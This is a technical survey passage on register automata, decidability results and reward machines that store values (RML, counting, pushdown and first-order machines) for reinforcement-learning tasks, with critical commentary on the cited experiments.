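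Step 4 matters when a cell contains few values. If a scale reports whole kilograms and a cell contains only the weights 19 and 20, an automaton that has stored both cannot read a third weight from that cell. If the weights are real numbers and the cell is an interval with more than one point, the cell always contains a weight the automaton has not stored.

The algorithm also requires that no two registers hold the same letter. A program can convert any symbolic register automaton into this form by recording in the states which registers hold the same letter. For n states and k registers, the converted automaton has on the order of n · kᵏ states and one extra register.

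D'Antoni and colleagues bound the size of the normalised automaton at order n · k · 2ᵐ states, where m is the number of transitions. This looks too low, because each copy of a state records a separate minterm for every register, and 2ᵐ minterms allow up to (2ᵐ)ᵏ such records. For m = 2 and k = 10, that is about a million, while k · 2ᵐ is 40. The number of states is finite either way, so emptiness remains decidable.

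### Small machines with slow proofs

D'Antoni and colleagues tested their automata on 19 search patterns with back-references, which require a later piece of text to repeat an earlier one. For each pattern, they also tried to build an equivalent SFA that keeps the stored characters in its states.

| Pattern | Registers | States with registers | States of the SFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| names with matching initials | 3 | 7 | 3,201 |
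| IP addresses, 2 matching positions | 3 | 44 | 4,013 |
| IP addresses, 3 matching positions | 4 | 44 | 39,113 |
| IP addresses, 4 matching positions | 5 | 44 | 372,113 |
| IP addresses, 6 matching positions | 7 | 44 | did not fit in memory |

The SFA did not fit in memory for 13 of the 19 patterns. These included all ten that compare product codes, where a register can hold any of 2¹⁶ characters.

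The automata with registers checked tens of millions of characters in under ten seconds, and their running time grew in proportion to the length of the text. On average, they were 50 times faster than Java's standard regular expression library, which ran out of stack space on some texts of only 20,000 characters.

Proofs about the automata took much longer. For the IP pattern, deciding whether the automaton accepts anything took 0.125 seconds with three registers, 1.3 with four and 18.4 with five. With seven, the program hit the 300-second limit. All these automata have 44 states and 46 transitions, so the additional registers must cause the slowdown. From three to four registers and from four to five, the time grew by factors of about 10 and 14, while kᵏ, where k is the number of registers, grows by about 9 and 12. This fits the explanation of D'Antoni and colleagues, who attribute the slowdown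 to the conversion that keeps registers from holding equal letters.

Comparing two automata was even harder. The program took 25 seconds to prove that every text with matching three-character product codes and matching lot numbers also has matching product codes. D'Antoni and colleagues found no other tool that could prove this. With codes one character longer, the same kind of proof exceeded the time limit. Task B needs only one register, so it should avoid most of this computation.

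### What nondeterminism costs

Suppose the letters are weights and the task is to recognise trips on which some weight occurs twice. A nondeterministic automaton with one register can do this. It stays in its starting state, stores one weight at any point, and moves to a final state if it reads the same weight again. If a weight occurs twice, at least one run stores it at its first occurrence.

No symbolic register automaton over the real numbers can check the opposite condition, that no weight occurs twice. Suppose an automaton with k registers recognises the trips that meet this condition.

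1. Its guards divide the weights into finitely many cells, so one cell contains infinitely many weights. Choose k + 2 different weights from it that no register holds at the start. The automaton accepts the word made of these weights.
2. Before the last letter, the automaton has read k + 1 different weights but has only k registers. Some earlier weight c is therefore in no register.
3. Replace the last letter with c. It satisfies the same guards as the original letter and, like it, differs from the content of every register.
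4. The automaton can therefore take the same last transition, and it accepts a word in which c occurs twice.

So nondeterministic symbolic register automata are not closed under complement. They also cannot always be made deterministic. If the "some weight occurs twice" automaton had a deterministic version, completing it and swapping its final and non-final states would give an automaton that recognises the trips without repeats.

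| | SFA | Deterministic, with registers | Nondeterministic, with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | always exists | always exists | always exists |
| Complement | always exists | always exists | may not exist |
| Emptiness | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Equivalence | decidable | decidable | undecidable |

Equivalence is already undecidable for register automata without guards. Chen, Lengál and colleagues (2017), in *Register automata with linear arithmetic*, attribute this to a reduction from Post's correspondence problem, which asks whether some sequence of given string pairs spells the same text on both sides. They also list emptiness for these automata, and equivalence for the deterministic ones, as PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

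The algorithm of D'Antoni and colleagues compares two deterministic automata without going through their infinitely many configurations. It works on the normalised automata and keeps triples, each made of a state from each automaton and a list of which registers hold the same value. For each triple, it checks that both states are final or neither is, and that each automaton can match every transition of the other. It then adds the triples that those transitions lead to. The algorithm stops because there are only finitely many triples.

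The automaton for Task B is deterministic, so its designer can still complement it and compare it with other versions.

### Equality, order and tolerance

Equality is a poor test for real sensor readings. If the measurement error is a continuous random quantity, two readings of the same load are almost never equal, so the automaton for Task B would reject almost every correct trip.

A more useful condition is |a − r| ≤ 0.5, which holds when the new weight is within 0.5 kg of the stored one. Symbolic register automata can't express it, because their guards apply only to the current letter and their registers support only equality tests. After storing 12.0, such an automaton can't distinguish two new weights in the same cell, even if one is just inside the tolerance and the other just outside.

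Task C needs to compare weights by order. Vaandrager and Midya define register automata whose guards may apply any chosen relation to the current letter and the registers. With the relation ≤, Task C needs one register r. The automaton stores the first weight in r, then accepts each new weight a only if a ≤ r and replaces the stored weight with a.

Emptiness remains decidable over the rational numbers when an automaton can compare values by order. There is another rational number between any two, so a program that checks emptiness only has to track the order of the values in the registers. Finitely many registers have finitely many possible orders. The problem remains PSPACE-complete, as it is with equality alone.

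Vaandrager and Midya's definition also permits arithmetic. One of their examples is a controller that stores a target value sp, a gain K and a sensor reading sv, and outputs K · (sp − sv) if the result lies between −30 and 30. With relations this general, it is undecidable whether the automaton might use a register before storing anything in it. A designer can usually avoid the problem by making every path in the diagram store a value before a guard uses it. In the Task B automaton, every path to *at base, weight* first passes through *at bay, weight*.

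Learning such machines from their behaviour also takes a lot of testing. Vaandrager and Midya report that RALib, a program that learns register automata, needed more than 200,000 inputs and resets to learn 6-to-8-state models of the software that handles internet connections in common operating systems. Current programs of this kind cannot learn the arithmetic in the controller example from inputs and outputs alone.

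### How arithmetic simulates a two-counter machine

A two-counter machine is a simple computer. Its program is a numbered list of instructions, and its memory is two whole numbers, c and d, which start at 0. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or test whether it is 0 and continue at one of two lines depending on the result. These machines can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, so no program can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

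An automaton with two registers can simulate such a machine if its guards can compare a letter with a stored value plus or minus 1. The automaton has one state for each line of the machine's program.

| Instruction | Guard | Register | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| add 1 to c, go to line 5 | a = c + 1 | store a in c | *line 5* |
| subtract 1 from c, go to line 6 | a = c − 1 | store a in c | *line 6* |
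| if c = 0, go to line 7, | a = c ∧ a = 0 | | *line 7* |
| otherwise go to line 8 | a = c ∧ a > 0 | | *line 8* |

Each instruction allows exactly one letter, so the automaton has only one run, which repeats the two-counter machine's computation step by step. The halting line is the only final state and has no transitions out of it. The automaton accepts some word exactly when the machine halts, so a program that decided emptiness would also decide halting.

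Tolerances are enough for this argument. If the guards can require a letter a to be at most r + 0.5 and also at least r + 0.5, together they require a = r + 0.5, which gives a counter that moves in steps of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues call it a folklore belief that even the simplest arithmetic on registers makes most interesting questions undecidable. But the simulation depends on repeatedly overwriting a register with a value calculated from its old content. Task B with a tolerance stores one weight and never changes it, so it does no such overwriting.

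If an automaton writes to each register at most once, its guards can use linear real arithmetic and emptiness is still decidable. To decide it, a program can treat the stored values as unknown constants r₁, …, r_k. For each transition, it computes which values of these constants let some letter satisfy the guard. This gives finitely many conditions on the constants. For each satisfiable combination of conditions, the program searches the graph using only the transitions that the combination allows. For Task B with a tolerance, some letter satisfies |a − r| ≤ 0.5 whatever the value of r, so the search reaches *done*.

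### Separate registers for control and arithmetic

Chen and colleagues allow a register to change any number of times, but they restrict how the automaton can use the result. Their automata read rational numbers and have two kinds of registers:

- A control variable can appear in guards, which compare values by order. It can only receive a copy of the current letter or of another control variable.
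- A data variable can receive any linear combination of the letter and all variables, such as y + 2a − 3. It can never appear in a guard.

At the end of a word, the automaton outputs a linear combination of its variables, so it can add up all the weights on a trip, count the readings above 20 kg, or count how often the highest weight occurred. For Task B, it could keep the bay weight in a control variable and output the difference between this weight and the weight at the base. It could not accept or reject the trip based on this difference, because no guard can test a data variable.

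A program can decide in exponential time whether such an automaton ever outputs a nonzero number, but no program can decide whether it ever outputs 0, even if the automaton is deterministic.

This difference arises because the output along any fixed path is a linear function of the letters. For each state, the decision procedure only has to compute the smallest flat space (a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all reachable contents of the variables. Karr's algorithm does this by starting with a single point and adding a dimension whenever a transition leads outside the current space, which can happen at most as many times as there are variables. The output is 0 on every word the automaton accepts exactly when it is 0 everywhere in the spaces for the final states. But the reachable points may not fill the space, so we can't determine from the space alone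 whether any of them gives 0.

Guards increase the amount of computation because the program needs a separate copy of each state for every ordering of the control variables and the current letter. Chen and colleagues put the number of orderings at 2ᵏ · (k + 1)! for k control variables, which is 23,040 for k = 5.

The result also lets a program compare two deterministic automata. The program builds a third automaton that outputs the difference between their outputs, or 1 if only one of them accepts the word, and checks whether this third automaton can output anything but 0.

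Small extensions remove these guarantees. Even the question about non-zero outputs becomes undecidable if guards can compare two data variables, or if they can read a single binary digit of one variable, the last before the point. Chen and colleagues show that, in the second case, one number can hold the whole memory tape of a general-purpose computer, with two binary digits for each cell. Multiplying the number by 4 or by ¼ moves the tape by one cell, and the guard reads the digit at the current position.

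### Comparing neighbouring letters

The extended symbolic automata of the previous section have no registers, but each of their transitions can read several letters at once. D'Antoni and colleagues point out that extended automata and symbolic register automata cannot replace each other. An extended automaton can require two neighbouring weights to differ by at most 0.5 kg, which a symbolic register automaton cannot do because it can compare two weights only for equality. But a symbolic register automaton can compare the weights at the bay and the base however many steps lie between them, whereas an extended automaton can only compare letters within a fixed distance.

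Emptiness is easy to decide for a single extended automaton. No two transitions in a run read the same position in the word, so a program can check each guard separately. The same question is undecidable for the intersection of two extended automata, because answering it would decide whether a two-counter machine halts. Let each letter be a triple (line, c, d) describing the machine's whole state at one moment. One automaton reads the letters in pairs and checks that the second letter follows from the first, the fourth from the third, and so on. The other starts one letter later and checks that the third follows from the second, the fifth from the fourth, and so on. If they also check that the first letter is the start and the last is a halt, both automata accept a word exactly when it is the complete record of a halting computation.

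As in the intersection for Task C, neither automaton stores anything between transitions, but their overlapping checks connect every letter to the next.

### Lookahead in temporal logic

A temporal formula can compare neighbouring letters directly if it can refer to the next value of a variable. Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, introduce two lookahead terms for this purpose. Both ○w and its weak version ○̃w stand for the value of w at the next step. They differ only at the last step, where there is no next value: a comparison with ○w is then false, while a comparison that contains only the weak version is true. Task C becomes

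$$G(\widetilde{\bigcirc}w\le w).$$

With ○w instead, no finite trip could satisfy the formula, because every step would need another one after it.

Geatti and colleagues prove that, without lookahead, replacing the comparisons with propositions turns the logic into ordinary temporal logic over finite words. This is the logical counterpart of dividing an SFA's alphabet into cells. With lookahead, a formula can also limit the weight at every second step, which ordinary temporal logic cannot do. To do this, each letter has an additional component n that starts at 0 and satisfies ○̃n = n + 1, and the formula requires w ≤ 10 whenever n is even.

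An additional component can also carry a value over any distance. Let m be a number that never changes during the trip. Task B is then

$$G(\widetilde{\bigcirc}m=m)\wedge\Big[(x<8)\;U\;\Big(x\ge 8\wedge w=m\wedge X\big((x>2)\;U\;(x\le 2\wedge w=m)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

Here X means "at the next step", and φ U ψ means that ψ holds at some step and φ holds at every step before it. A trip meets Task B exactly when some value of m makes the formula true. Looking ahead by one step can therefore replace a register, as long as the letters can hold the stored value.

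Formulas with lookahead can also describe counters, through conditions such as ○c = c + 1, so in general no program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. If the logic of the basic comparisons is decidable, a program can search for satisfying words of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. It will eventually find one if one exists, but otherwise the search may never end. Geatti and colleagues implemented such a search in a solver called BLACK, which also proved some formulas unsatisfiable in their tests.

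*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that makes the basic search run forever. At the start, x is negative and y is 1. The example requires that y rise and x not rise at each step until the two are equal. They never can be, but every attempt leaves open the possibility that they will be equal at a later step.

Their solution is to summarise the past in a formula about the current values. At the start of the example, the summary is x < 0 and y = 1. After one step it becomes x < 0 and y > 1, and it stays the same from then on. Since further steps add no new possibilities, the program can stop and report that the original formula is unsatisfiable. The method fails for a counter, whose summaries c = 0, c = 1, c = 2 and so on never repeat.

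Geatti and colleagues prove that their procedure always stops for several kinds of formula. One kind never compares values from different steps. Another allows such comparisons in arithmetic, but only between two variables or between a variable and a constant. The formulas for Tasks B and C are of this second kind, so a program can decide whether either is satisfiable, alone or combined with other requirements of the same kind. A tolerance such as w − m ≤ 0.5 is not allowed in this kind because it involves a subtraction. Olivieri and colleagues exclude all lookahead from their reward formulas partly to protect decidability, but Task C does not require giving up decidability.

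## Which reward machines can use remembered values, and at what cost?

Reward machines built on the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) can check Task B because a variable in their specification can store an observed value and constrain what must happen later. Other extensions of reward machines store counts, sequences of symbols or sets of visited objects, but none of these is enough for Task B with real-valued weights. Storing a value keeps the specification short, but the agent still has to learn what to do for each stored value.

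### Variables that bind to observations

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language from runtime verification, the practice of checking a system's behaviour while it runs. The language's inputs are events, which are sets of named values. For example, one event might have the action "move", the direction "north" and the distance 3. A specification consists of event types, which are patterns for single events, and terms, which combine event types into sequences, with operators for choice, repetition and if-else.

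In their main example, the event type move(x, y) matches any move, with x standing for its direction and y for its distance. The term asks for a first move and then a second one that depends on it. If the agent moves north by 3, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first event, x and y have no values, so any move matches.
2. The event binds x to "north" and y to 3.
3. The condition x = "north" is true, so the monitor replaces the term with what remains to be done, move("south", 3).
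4. Only a move south by exactly 3 satisfies this. A move south by 4 violates the specification.

The same specification works for a distance of 300 or 2.75. (As written, it also requires a first move east to be followed by a move north, because the "else" branch covers every direction other than north. It was probably meant for south only.)

The monitor's state is the remaining term with the values filled in, so move("south", 3) and move("south", 4) are different states even though they come from the same part of the specification. These states correspond to the configurations of a register automaton.

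Task B could look like this in the same style:

```
early      matches {x: p} with p < 8;
bay(v)     matches {x: p, w: v} with p >= 8;
returning  matches {x: p} with p > 2;
base(v)    matches {x: p, w: v} with p <= 2;

Main = early* {let v; bay(v) returning* base(v) all};
```

The star allows any number of repetitions, and "all" accepts whatever follows. On the trip (9, 12), (6, 12), (1, 12), the first observation binds v to 12 and leaves the term "returning* base(12) all". The second observation leaves the term unchanged, and the third matches base(12). On the trip (9, 12), (5, 11), (1, 10), the last observation matches neither "returning" nor base(12), so the trip fails. Unlike a register in the previous section's automaton, an RML variable can store the weight alone, so the monitor can read x and w together.

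After each event, the monitor outputs one of four verdicts: the specification is satisfied for good, satisfied for now, not yet satisfied, or impossible to satisfy. A separate component turns the verdict into a reward and can also reward the agent whenever the remaining term changes, since a change usually indicates progress.

### An experiment with numbers

Donnelly and colleagues tested their machines on a grid with letters on some of its squares. The letter A shows a number N once. The agent must then visit B, then C, and then make N visits to D. It fails if it visits a letter out of order. The specification stores N in a variable n and subtracts 1 from it at each visit to D.

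The agents with RML learned the task for every N from 1 to 10, with 20 training runs of tabular Q-learning for each value. For comparison, two other groups of agents used counting reward automata, which store whole numbers in counters. One group used ordinary Q-learning, and the other also updated its estimates for machine states and counter values other than its current ones. For N up to 3, the agents with RML learned faster than the first group and more slowly than the second. For larger N, both counter groups failed to learn the task.

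They failed because a counting automaton needs a separate transition for every number that A can show, and Donnelly and colleagues gave the rival machine transitions only for 1, 2 and 3. Donnelly and colleagues say that they chose this limit arbitrarily and that any other limit would cause the same failure above it. But seven more transitions would have covered the whole tested range, without any new states or counters. The result shows that an RML specification does not need a list of possible numbers, but not that counters are worse for learning when the list is complete.

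The comparison of learning speeds is also imperfect, because the two kinds of machine gave different rewards. With RML, the agent received 100 for success, −40 for failure and 10 for each change of the monitor's state. With counters, it received 1 for each step of progress and −1 for failure.

Each N had its own training runs, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent can handle a number it has never seen. A table would only partly help. If an agent has learned the task for N = 7 and then reads 8, every monitor state that contains 8 is new to it. After its first visit to D, seven visits remain, and it is in monitor states it already knows.

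### Showing the agent the monitor's state

An agent next to C cannot tell from its position whether to move there, because the move is correct if it has already visited A and B and fails otherwise. RMLGym, an earlier framework that also computes rewards with RML, hides the monitor's state from the agent, so the same move in the same place can earn different rewards. The newer machines show the agent both the environment state and the monitor state, as in the product for ordinary reward machines.

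With N fixed at 1 and 1,000 training episodes, agents that saw the monitor's state learned to succeed every time, even without the rewards for intermediate progress. Agents trained with RMLGym did not learn the task reliably. Donnelly and colleagues had tuned RMLGym's settings for this task, but those settings included a lot of exploration. If the exploration rate falls once per episode, about 28% of the RMLGym agents' actions were still random at the end of training, compared with almost none for the other agents. Part of the difference in success rates could therefore come from random moves during the measurement.

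### How long the specifications are

Donnelly and colleagues also compared the size of specifications for a conditional task. The agent sees A N times, then B, and must then go to C if N < M and to D otherwise, where M is a constant. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each count below M, so its size grows in proportion to M. In RML, the specification stores the count in one parameter and compares it with M, so its length stays the same. (The formula they print has C and D the wrong way round, which does not affect its length.)

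One counter is enough for a counting reward automaton, although they claim that it also needs M states or M counters because its transitions can only test whether a counter is zero. The first A adds M − 1 to the counter, and every later A subtracts 1 unless the counter is already 0. When B appears, the counter is above 0 exactly when N < M. A counting automaton can add any constant in a single transition, so neither the number of states nor the number of counters depends on M. RML is still easier to write, but for this task it has no advantage in how size grows with M.

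### What the agent pays for stored values

If the stored number has no upper limit, the monitor can have infinitely many states, and tabular Q-learning then loses its convergence guarantee. With a real-valued scale, the monitor would store a weight that the agent has never carried before on almost every trip in Task B, so the agent's table would contain nothing learned about the way back with that weight.

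Donnelly and colleagues suggest giving a neural network the monitor's state as a list of numbers. If the list only marks which parameters are active, it may lose information the task requires. If it contains the stored number itself, the network can treat 12.0 and 12.1 kg as similar, but convergence is still not guaranteed. Their experiments avoid the problem by using tasks with finitely many monitor states.

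Even when the weights are whole numbers from 0 to 20, the monitor for Task B has 21 states for the way back. The agent needs as many table entries for these states as it did when a wrapper added the stored weight to the observation. RML's advantage over the wrapper is that a single specification contains the whole task, including the edge of the bay and the rule for storing the weight.

Using one step to update several machine states at once also becomes harder. QSRM, the algorithm for Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines, updates the table for every machine state, which is impossible if there are infinitely many states. Donnelly and colleagues leave this kind of update for RML to future work.

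They also leave open exactly what the language can express and which questions about its specifications a program can decide. Probably no program can decide, for every specification, whether any sequence of events satisfies it. Definitions in RML can carry a number, add 1 to it, subtract 1 from it and test it. If a definition can carry two such numbers, a specification can simulate a two-counter machine, which makes the question undecidable. The specification for Task B does no arithmetic with its stored weight, so this argument does not apply to it.

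### Counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) extends ordinary reward machines with counters that hold non-negative integers. A transition normally reads a set of labels, tests which counters are 0, and adds a fixed number to each counter. Silent transitions change the counters without reading input.

In one office-grid task that counters make possible, the agent has to collect all the mail, whose amount varies between episodes, then make one coffee for each person who has mail, and finally deliver everything. A machine with two counters and three states, plus final states, can handle any amount of mail. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of subtask and counts, so its number of states grows with the largest permitted amount of mail.

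In a letter-grid task where the agent must see A N times, then B and C, and then D N times, a single counting automaton covers every N. Bester and colleagues had to give the competing methods a separate reward machine for each N, and those methods needed more environment steps to learn the task.

Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, and Bester and colleagues conclude that their machines can model any reward function expressible in a formal language. The subtitle of Bester's master's thesis on the same machines, *Counting Reward Automata* (2024), mentions only "decidable formal languages". The narrower claim is safer, because a reward machine must produce a reward at every step and cannot make silent transitions forever.

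The machine cannot do Task B with real-valued weights, however much computing power it has, because it reads only labels from a finite alphabet, and some different weights must share a label.

If the scale reports whole grams from 0 to 20 kg, each of the 20,001 readings can have its own label. The machine can add the reading at the bay to one counter and the reading at the base to another, then repeatedly reduce both by 1 in silent transitions. The readings were equal if both counters reach 0 together. This takes only a few states, but the machine needs a separate transition for every reading.

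Bester and colleagues limit episode length during learning, which also limits the counters. With at most 100 steps and increments of at most 1, two counters have 101² = 10,201 combinations of values. Their fastest algorithm converges under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, but at each step it updates the entries for every combination in every non-final machine state. They note that, in practice, a program can restrict these updates to counter values it has already encountered.

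### Stacks

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues add a stack to reward machines in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A stack is a list of symbols that the machine can read and change only at the top. Each transition depends on the current label and the top symbol, and can remove that symbol or replace it with others.

A stack suits tasks in which the agent must undo earlier actions in reverse order. In one such task, the agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way back, it removes them one by one and checks that the agent makes the opposite move each time. A finite automaton can't do this if the route can be arbitrarily long.

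A policy that depends on the whole stack can become very large, because there are 4²⁰ (about 10¹²) possible routes of 20 moves. But the agent only needs the top symbol to choose its next move on the way back, so Varricchione and colleagues also trained agents that saw only that symbol. They compared both kinds with agents that used counting automata. The table shows which agents learned the task.

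| Agent | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack, sees the top symbol | yes | yes | yes |
| stack, sees all symbols | yes | no | no |
| counters, ordinary Q-learning | yes | no | no |
| counters, updates for all counter values | no | no | no |

The counting automaton has to store the route as one large number, with a digit from 0 to 3 for each move. Since each transition can only add a constant, adding a digit takes more transitions as the route grows. Varricchione and colleagues suspect that many episodes ended early because they hit the limit on computing time. But on a counting task in the letter grid, the best counting agent did about as well as the agent that saw only the top of the stack.

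In other tasks, hiding most of the stack may lead to a worse policy. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for this, which calculates the best possible values with the whole stack visible, then checks whether states with the same top symbols always have the same value and the same best actions. If they do, the hidden symbols don't matter. However, the test has to limit the stack's height and solve the large problem that the smaller policy was meant to avoid.

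They also used a continuous environment, in which the agent touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9. It must then go through the numbers in reverse order, touching ball 0 for each even number and ball 1 for each odd one. The agent with the machine learned the task on both maps. An agent with a recurrent neural network instead of the machine improved considerably on the smaller map, though less reliably, and did not learn the task on the larger one.

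The machine in this task stores only whether each number is even or odd. Pushdown reward machines cannot do Task B with real-valued weights, because the task requires storing a value from an infinite set and each stack symbol comes from a finite list. They can do it with weights in whole grams if the stack has a symbol for each of the 20,001 readings. At the bay, the machine stores the symbol for the reading, and at the base it compares that symbol with the label. An agent that sees the top symbol has all the information it needs.

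### Statements about all objects

*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) introduces first-order reward machines, whose transitions can have conditions such as "all yellow checkpoints" or "some blue checkpoint". The labelling function outputs facts about individual objects, such as that the agent is at checkpoint 4 and that this checkpoint is blue. One task in the paper is to visit all the yellow checkpoints, then any blue one, and then a goal.

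An ordinary reward machine needs separate states to record which yellow checkpoints the agent has visited. A first-order machine replaces them with a single state and a buffer, which holds all observations since the machine entered that state. The condition "all yellow checkpoints" becomes true once every yellow checkpoint appears in the buffer, and the machine empties the buffer when it moves to another state.

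The agent needs this information too, so Ardon and colleagues add one true-or-false value per checkpoint to what it observes. Six yellow checkpoints give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. As with RML, the machine has fewer states than an ordinary reward machine, but the agent still has to distinguish the same situations.

The main benefit is that the machines are easier to learn from experience and to reuse. In the hardest of three tasks, the agent must visit a blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and the goal, in that order. Ardon and colleagues' method learned a correct machine, while an older method for ordinary reward machines timed out. An agent that started with the machine and policies from an environment with two yellow checkpoints also learned much faster in environments with four and six. Krug and Neider object that these machines still need a labelling function, and that someone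 has to fix any numerical interval in advance.

The conditions cannot use the buffer as the memory that Task B needs. Each "all" or "some" applies to a single fact, so a condition can require that some weight is present now, but not that it is the same as an earlier one. The machine would also have emptied the buffer when it changed state at the bay. If there are finitely many weights, the machine can use a separate state for each, as an ordinary reward machine can.

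### Registers for partial success

Storing real numbers in registers is not enough if the specification language cannot refer to them. In *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020), the user describes a task with operators for reaching a goal, maintaining a condition, doing one task after another, and choosing between tasks. A program translates the description into a task monitor with registers.

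The general definition of a task monitor allows a transition to depend on the registers as well as on the environment's state, so a monitor could store the weight at the bay and compare it with the weight at the base. But users write a task description rather than the monitor, and each condition in the description language concerns a single state, so the language cannot express Task B. The registers in the resulting monitors record how well the agent has met each requirement, such as the smallest distance it has kept from an obstacle. The monitor uses them to give partial credit, which helped agents reach a success rate of at least 97% on every task in the tests.

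Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use registers for a similar purpose. Their monitors store degrees of satisfaction between 0 and 1, such as the highest value a condition has reached so far, and compute rewards from them. The stored values do not affect which state the monitor enters next. Agents trained with these monitors did at least as well as agents trained with monitors that treat every formula as true or false, and did better in some environments.

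Adalat and Belardinelli's definition of the product leaves the register values out of the agent's state, even though the reward depends on them. Suppose the reward is the highest value reached so far, and two episodes arrive at the same place with highest values of 0.9 and 0.2. The agent sees the same state in both but receives different rewards, as the agents in RMLGym did. They state that a policy based only on the product's current state is sufficient, but in this example that would require adding the register values to the state.
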